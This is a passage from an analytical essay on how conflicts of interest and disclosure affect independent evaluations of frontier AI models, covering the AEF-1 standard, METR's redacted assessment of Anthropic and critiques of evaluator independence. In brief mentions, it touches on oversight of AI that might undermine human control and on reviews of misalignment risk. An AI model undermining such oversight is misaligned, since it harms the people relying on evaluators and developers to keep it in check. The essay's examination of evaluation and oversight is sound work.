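- **Disclosure (2.4).** The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. A checklist asks about particular ties, including whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors.

AEF-1 appears to allow payment by a developer if it is disclosed. Transluce designed its policy to meet requirement 2.3, and that policy permits paid evaluations. Under 2.2, a developer could presumably pay for an evaluation as long as the payment did not give the developer control. It is hard to say when a payment starts to do that. A fee that makes up 2% of an evaluator's income probably gives the developer little power, while one that makes up 80% could give it a great deal, even without a contract clause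 about control.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is stricter. Besides restricting other commercial business, it rules out evaluators that frontier AI companies own or govern, and any payment that depends on the findings. It also calls for funding arrangements that assure evaluators they will keep their income after an unflattering report. Disclosure does not provide that assurance, since an evaluator can reveal exactly who pays it and still fear losing the money.

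METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters of AEF-1. More than 200 people have signed the letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but the signatures do not bind any developer to follow it.

### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 lets evaluators with serious conflicts describe themselves as independent. In an invented example, a man leaves the AI company he co-founded with his sister and gives her his shares. He then starts an evaluation organisation with money from a charity run by the company's main investor. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a much better-paid job there. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on AEF-1's checklist would catch any of this.

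The objection about jobs has the clearest real examples. The checklist asks only whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or its direct competitors, which leaves out people who have just left and people who are about to join. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman gives three cases:

- One member of the team that assessed Anthropic in autumn 2026 was in talks with the company about a job. The team could still answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.
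- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and whom OpenAI credited as a contributor to the system card for its GPT-4o model, later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- A researcher who had moved from OpenAI to METR worked on a METR report that covered OpenAI. The AEF-1 checklist in that report did not mention the earlier job.

Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures in the report. METR therefore told readers about a conflict that the checklist question did not cover, so this case shows that the question is badly worded, not that an evaluator used the gap to hide something. An evaluator hoping for a job offer has an obvious reason to please the company, perhaps more than a current employee with a secure position. Asking about the past few years and any pending offers would easily fix this.

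Even if requirement 2.4 of AEF-1 covers every relevant conflict, including those the checklist doesn't mention, evaluators still have to recognise their own conflicts, and people who feel honest are poor at that. METR tries to deal with this by asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. Bak-Coleman quotes this test with approval and doubts that the field would pass it. But METR's staff have to imagine the outsider, and the research that Cain reviewed suggests they will imagine one who sides with them. A specific question about recent jobs leaves less room for this bias.

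Bak-Coleman also objects to how AEF-1 deals with relatives, friends and colleagues. AEF-1 covers direct equity held by a spouse, partner or dependent, but the sister in the invented example is none of these. Extending the rule to siblings and parents would be simple. Friendships are much harder to define, and most experts in a field as small as AI evaluation probably know people at the companies. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend at a developer would leave few qualified evaluators.

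Bak-Coleman discusses competitors using Goodfire as the example. Requirement 2.2 applies only to control by the developer being evaluated, so it would allow OpenAI to control an evaluator of Anthropic, or the reverse. AEF-1 would still require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their treatment guidelines. A panelist with ties to a company that makes a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that affect it. The Forum's open letter partly closes the gap in Requirement 2.2 for embedded evaluators, because it excludes those owned or governed by any frontier AI company. It is less clear whether it also excludes evaluators in which a competitor holds a small stake.

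The broadest objection concerns donors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that fund evaluators. METR, for instance, lists recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its sources of support. Much of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first major investment round in 2021. METR can therefore truthfully say that it takes no money from AI companies, even though it receives some from an early investor in one.

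How much this matters depends on the donor. Someone who invested in an AI company and also funds research into the dangers of AI may care more about safety than profit. Bak-Coleman expects this kind of reply, and argues that the public's perception of independence matters as well as donors' intentions. A rule against every donor with a stake in AI would be impractical, since anyone who owns a broad share fund has money in Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Evaluators could instead disclose donors with large direct holdings in a developer. They would need to ask donors about their investments, and some donors might choose to give elsewhere.

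Bak-Coleman adds that evaluators have to think about future access. An evaluator with no financial tie to a developer still needs the developer's permission to test its next model, and the developer might refuse after harsh findings.

After the first of these two posts, people involved in AEF-1 contacted Bak-Coleman and pointed to the standard as evidence that they care about independence. The second post, which examines the standard in detail, appeared on December 3, 2026, so the Forum has had little time to respond publicly.

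### What governments ask for

Governments now encourage or require developers to disclose outside testing. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks from a new model. It does not require them to disclose what they paid those evaluators, whereas rules the SEC adopted in 2000 require companies to disclose what they pay their auditors.

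The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified, independent external evaluators test models that could pose large-scale risks. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they search early enough and cannot find a suitable evaluator.

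The EU's AI Office held a workshop on what "independent" means for AI evaluators and published a report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A loose definition would let in evaluators with large financial ties to developers. A very strict one would leave fewer evaluators to choose from, so more developers might be able to say they had looked for one and failed to find one.

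Government institutes have also been working on shared guidance through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the EU. The network's best-practice document, issued in July 2026, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI (NAAIMES, 2026). Separate advice from one member, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends that evaluators explain why they developed an evaluation, which risks or opportunities it tests for and where its results apply. Those explanations help readers interpret a result, but an evaluator could provide all of them without revealing who paid for the work.

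In the United States, the main commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. Anthropic, one of the signatories, says the companies that signed pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. If the companies also pay those auditors, the system will be issuer-pays, as it is for audits of company accounts.

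## Would disclosure protect people who rely on AI evaluations?

Disclosure would probably protect readers of AI evaluations somewhat, mainly by giving evaluators a reason to turn down developers' money. It would help regulators and large business buyers more than the public, and it would do little to reduce developers' control over what evaluators can see and publish. This is an inference from experiments on coins, houses, lotteries, doctors and journal reviewers, none of which involved AI evaluators or their readers.

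### How AI evaluation differs from the experiments

The effect of disclosure in the earlier evidence depended partly on whether advisers could refuse the money and whether the audience could check the advice. It also seemed to depend on how expert the audience was, whether they dealt with the adviser repeatedly, and whether norms or penalties restrained the adviser. The table gives a rough judgement of whether each factor makes disclosure more useful to three kinds of reader.

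| Feature of AI evaluation | Regulators | Business buyers | The public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators can refuse the money | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Readers can check some results | Yes, if the law gives them access | Yes, for released models | Rarely |
| Some readers are experts | Somewhat | Only if they have testing staff | No |
| Evaluators deal repeatedly with readers and developers | Only if they track each evaluator's record | Only if they track each evaluator's record | Probably not |
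| Norms exist, but penalties are weak | Yes, if they can reject an evaluator's work | Only if they can hold the evaluator to a contract | Probably not |

The best reason for optimism is that disclosure may lead evaluators to refuse payments that create a conflict of interest. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, disclosure improved advice mainly by leading more advisers to refuse the conflict, and METR already turns down cash from developers. An evaluator's refusal protects every reader, including those who would never have read a disclosure. But an evaluator without donors may have no other funding if it refuses.

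Evaluators also can't refuse everything of value that a developer controls. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, and all five have given it access and tokens. An evaluator can buy its own tokens, but it can't examine an unreleased model or a company's internal records without permission. Its need for access is a conflict that comes with the job, like a surgeon's need to perform surgery.

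How far readers can check a result depends on what the evaluator tested. A company considering buying a released model can try it on its own tasks, much as Epoch AI ran its own test of o3. Outsiders can't do this with an unreleased model, and for the most serious risks, they might not know how to check even if they had access. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. An evaluator who is too reassuring about that risk can therefore plausibly deny any bias, like the adviser who says a jar of coins holds $24.

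Expertise may help less than expected. Medical journal reviewers did not change their ratings when they learned of authors' conflicts of interest, although large investors did discount analysts' recommendations, probably because they had seen how earlier ones turned out. A government institute that tests many models could build up similar experience with evaluators, but lawmakers usually have no such record to draw on. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) records what METR's president told a Senate subcommittee. The senators could at least question the witness directly, which newspaper readers can't do.

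Repeated dealings are less reassuring here than in the experiments on reputation, where advisers had to worry only about what their audience thought of them. An AI evaluator also has to worry about what the developer thinks, because the developer can deny it access to the next model. The developer will notice a harsh report as soon as it reads the draft, while the public may take years to discover that a report was too lenient. Credit rating agencies faced much the same problem.

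Professional norms could make evaluators who disclose a conflict either more or less biased. Sah found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers saw the norm as "clients first". A doctor's client is the patient, who is also the person harmed by bad advice. But if a developer hires a consulting firm to evaluate a model, the client is the developer, and a reminder to put clients first could make the firm's report more lenient. A charity that sees itself as working for the public might respond to the same reminder by being stricter. AEF-1 is voluntary, so an evaluator that breaks it risks its reputation but not a licence.

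One harm seen in the laboratory, where pressure led people to follow bad advice about lotteries, is unlikely to occur with AI evaluations. People usually read an evaluation without the evaluator present and can take their time, so they should feel little of that pressure.

### An invented failure rate

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI model fails at 12% of the tasks a buyer would give it. The developer pays an evaluator to test it, and the evaluator reports a failure rate of 9%. Readers are mildly sceptical of all such reports and settle on 10%. Because the bias makes the reported figure too low, the discount is the number of percentage points readers add back.

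| Invented case | Evaluator reports | Bias | Discount | Readers believe | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No disclosure | 9% | 3 | 1 | 10% | 2 too low |
| Disclosure, evaluator does not change | 9% | 3 | 2 | 11% | 1 too low |
| Disclosure, evaluator slips further | 7% | 5 | 2 | 9% | 3 too low |
| Disclosure, evaluator refuses the money | 12% | 0 | 0 | 12% | None |
| Disclosure, paid evaluator is accurate | 12% | 0 | 3 | 15% | 3 too high |

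Whether an error matters depends on the decision. Suppose a hospital will buy the model only if it fails at most 10% of the time. The hospital would wrongly buy it if there were no disclosure, or if disclosure led the evaluator to report 7%. In the other three cases, it would correctly reject the model. A shop that can tolerate a 13% failure rate should buy the model, and would in every case except the last, where readers overcorrect.

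Discounting a paid evaluation too little harms the buyers who most need a reliable model, while discounting it too much harms those who could safely use an imperfect one. A regulator worried about catastrophic accidents might therefore accept some overcorrection. But if readers mark down every paid evaluation by the same amount, regardless of quality, a developer gains less from paying for a rigorous one.

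The example also shows how many evaluators would have to refuse the money for disclosure to be worthwhile. Suppose they would all accept it without disclosure. With disclosure, a share *r* of them refuse and report 12%, while the rest report 7%. The average error is then

3 × (1 − r)

which is smaller than the original 2 points if more than a third of evaluators refuse. In Sah and Loewenstein's two experiments, disclosure reduced the share of advisers who accepted the conflict by about 48% and 59%. A somewhat weaker response among AI evaluators would still be enough. But refusing was cheap in those experiments, and in Kartal and Tremewan's the benefit of disclosure faded with experience.

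### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much faster Anthropic was improving its AI models, with unusually detailed disclosures about the work. Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have been surprising.

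METR took no payment from Anthropic, so readers do not need to trust the result less because of a fee. Anthropic did supply free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data for the assessment. These tokens probably give readers little reason to doubt the result, because they helped METR do this job, much as an auditor might use a desk in the client's office. Free tokens for METR's other research are a more valuable gift.

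The team member who had discussed a job with Anthropic received an offer and turned it down, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. A reader can reasonably conclude that the risk of bias was small, though it would help to know how much of the analysis that person did and when the talks took place. The colleague's review probably protects readers more than the disclosure does, because it could catch a mistake before publication.

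The disclosures about missing evidence are the most important. Anthropic used its right of redaction to remove a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to reveal the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The hidden material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

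A reader can't use this information to correct the estimate, because the hidden evidence might point to a higher or a lower figure, so the sensible response is to be less certain of it. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores put the speed-up at 1.9 times, but other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers who can't see the rest of the evidence have to trust METR's judgement that the answer is near two.

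Midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. Readers now know that the assessment doesn't cover this question. Most can do nothing about that, but a regulator could ask Anthropic for the figures.

It is hard to say which result Anthropic would have preferred, because fast improvement might attract investors and slow improvement might calm fears that AI development is getting out of control. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of that report was less definite. METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have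 told readers more. An unpaid evaluator with access to private documents could therefore correct a misleading impression, even without being able to publish everything it had seen.

METR's statements about redactions are useful partly because they differ from report to report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Readers can therefore trust its published evidence more than the evidence in the November assessment. A general notice that METR depends on developers for access would not help readers make this distinction, because it would apply equally to both reports.

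Readers find it harder to allow for a developer's right to block publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers never see the reviews that a developer vetoes. If a developer blocked one review in four because it was harsh, the reviewers who wrote the other three could all truthfully report that the developer had changed nothing. Readers would also need to know how many reviews the developer had blocked.

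The disclosures may not reach the public. In a one-sentence summary of its story about the November assessment, AP (2026) attributed the result to "an independent monitoring group". More specialised readers knew about the redactions but still changed their minds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the assessment persuaded many people to expect rapid AI progress sooner. A prominent warning about missing evidence therefore doesn't necessarily stop a report from influencing people, though their response may have been reasonable, since METR's judgement is evidence even when it can't publish all its reasons.

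### The dispute over publication

Developers and evaluators disagree about what evaluators should be allowed to publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But both companies privately sought significant control over publication, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

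The companies were worried that evaluators working inside their offices could carry trade secrets to competitors. Reuters reports that they discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The second measure could reduce leaks, but it would make the evaluator depend more on one company. An evaluator with access to four developers has less to lose by offending one of them than an evaluator with access to only one.

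EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team embedded at Anthropic had six members and that Anthropic could require some redactions. According to Brinsa, the terms of the November assessment gave METR control over its methods and conclusions and Anthropic control over the evidence. Those terms are consistent with Amodei's promise only if "key findings" excludes the evidence that readers would need to judge the conclusions.

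Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy for new models, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their own research. The second reason is serious, because publishing a faster way to build AI could increase the risk METR was assessing. But Anthropic also gains commercially from keeping the details secret, and readers can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction. A government institute could read the full version and confirm whether each redaction was necessary, which would tell readers much more than publishing the redaction rules would.

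### Gyges's critique of METR

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, citing first the personal ties that METR has disclosed. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks money is also a problem. METR refuses cash from developers but takes free tokens. Because developers sell tokens, Gyges doesn't accept that this makes METR financially independent. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant that METR received through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, back to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

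Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and too little power. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have legal authority.

METR's published criticism of Anthropic is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. In a May 2026 review of part of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised Anthropic's survey of how staff used its models, including its sample size and question wording. In a second review, published alongside the November assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But METR also considered it plausible that those models had already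 crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

These reviews show that METR can criticise Anthropic in public, but not how much harsher an evaluator without ties would have been, because no such evaluator has produced an assessment for comparison. According to Bot Mutiny, METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

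Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing personal views, offers a different reason to trust evaluators. If they publish as much evidence as possible, other scientists can judge their reasoning and identify any evaluators who are too friendly to the companies. Readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie outright, but would not have to rely on their judgement on difficult questions. Cotra thinks METR came fairly close to this in its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, although it did not publish its prompts.

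Public evidence is a good answer to worries about an evaluator's friendships and funding, because a biased evaluator has less room to mislead people who can check the analysis themselves. But Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from the November assessment, so readers had to depend on METR's judgement, and METR's ties to Anthropic mattered more.

Cotra doesn't equate evaluators with bank supervisors either. AI companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove cleanly, so Cotra thinks outside investigators should focus on producing evidence about the risks. Gyges and Cotra therefore partly agree about what METR can do now. Cotra's approach gives outside scientists a way to challenge the companies' claims, but it doesn't give an evaluator the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

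Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. This could help with conflicts that METR's staff don't recognise. But METR would presumably pay for the review, so the firm would have a conflict of its own. That conflict would at least be separate from the friendships and grants that worry Gyges.

Disclosure has already helped a critic, who used METR's own statements to start a public argument about links between evaluators and developers. Few readers would look for such links, but regulators could look for them more systematically if every evaluator had to report its ties in a standard form.

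### What a useful disclosure would contain

A notice that says only "the developer funded this evaluation" gives readers a reason for suspicion but little idea of what to do about it. For the invented failure rate of 9%, a more useful notice might state that:

- the developer paid the evaluator $600,000;
- this was 30% of the evaluator's revenue for the year, and the evaluator had no other business with the developer;
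- the developer could remove confidential material but could not change or block the findings, and it removed nothing that affected the 9% figure;
- the developer would benefit from a low failure rate.

Readers would learn little from the amount alone. A fee of $600,000 could keep a small non-profit running, but it would be less than 0.001% of Accenture's revenue. Disclosing the fee as a share of the evaluator's revenue would give readers a better idea of what the evaluator would lose by offending the developer. That share needs to include related business, such as Accenture's work helping companies use Anthropic's models. The disclosure should also give the dollar value of any free tokens.

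The notice should disclose any rights the developer has over publication, even when no money changes hands, because readers in Barrios and colleagues' survey were more worried by such rights than by consulting fees. It should state whether the developer could edit, redact, delay or veto the report, whether it did so, and whether the conclusions depend on anything it removed. METR's redaction statements already cover much of this.

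Readers also need to know which direction the bias is likely to go. A buyer who sees that the developer wanted a low failure rate knows to adjust the 9% upwards. Where the direction is unclear, as in METR's assessment of Anthropic, an honest evaluator would say so in the notice.

Even a notice with all of this would not show readers the size of the bias. A record comparing the evaluator's earlier paid reports with later independent tests could help. If those reports had understated failure rates by an average of 3 percentage points, a buyer could add 3 to the reported 9% and arrive at the true figure of 12%. Compiling the record would require repeated tests on comparable tasks, which are much easier to run for a released model than for a developer's private one. A regulator or government institute is better placed than a single buyer to keep it.

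Evaluators should know about the disclosure requirement before they negotiate a contract, while they can still refuse the money or insist on better publication rights. The disclosure should also appear next to the result in the developer's system card, since many readers will never open the evaluator's own report.

### Disclosure or removing the payment

Removing the developer's payment would protect readers without requiring them to estimate how the payment affected the assessment. But METR's assessment of Anthropic was unpaid, and Anthropic still controlled METR's access and redacted the evidence. A ban on payments would need separate rules on access and redaction.

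A ban could also leave evaluators with less money for testing. In the invented example, an unpaid evaluator who can afford to test only 100 tasks would typically miss the true failure rate by about 3.2 percentage points by chance, slightly more than the paid evaluator's original bias of 3 points. With 1,000 tasks, the typical error would fall to about 1 point. When several evaluators test the same model, chance errors tend to cancel out, but the bias from developers' payments doesn't if the developers all want a low figure. Small unpaid tests would therefore be more useful to a regulator who could combine them than to a buyer who saw only one.

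Developers could instead pay into a common fund, or a public body could assign evaluators to them at random. Either approach could let developers keep funding evaluations while making it harder for them to reward a lenient evaluator with more work. Disclosure would still be useful for other business ties, job offers and redactions.
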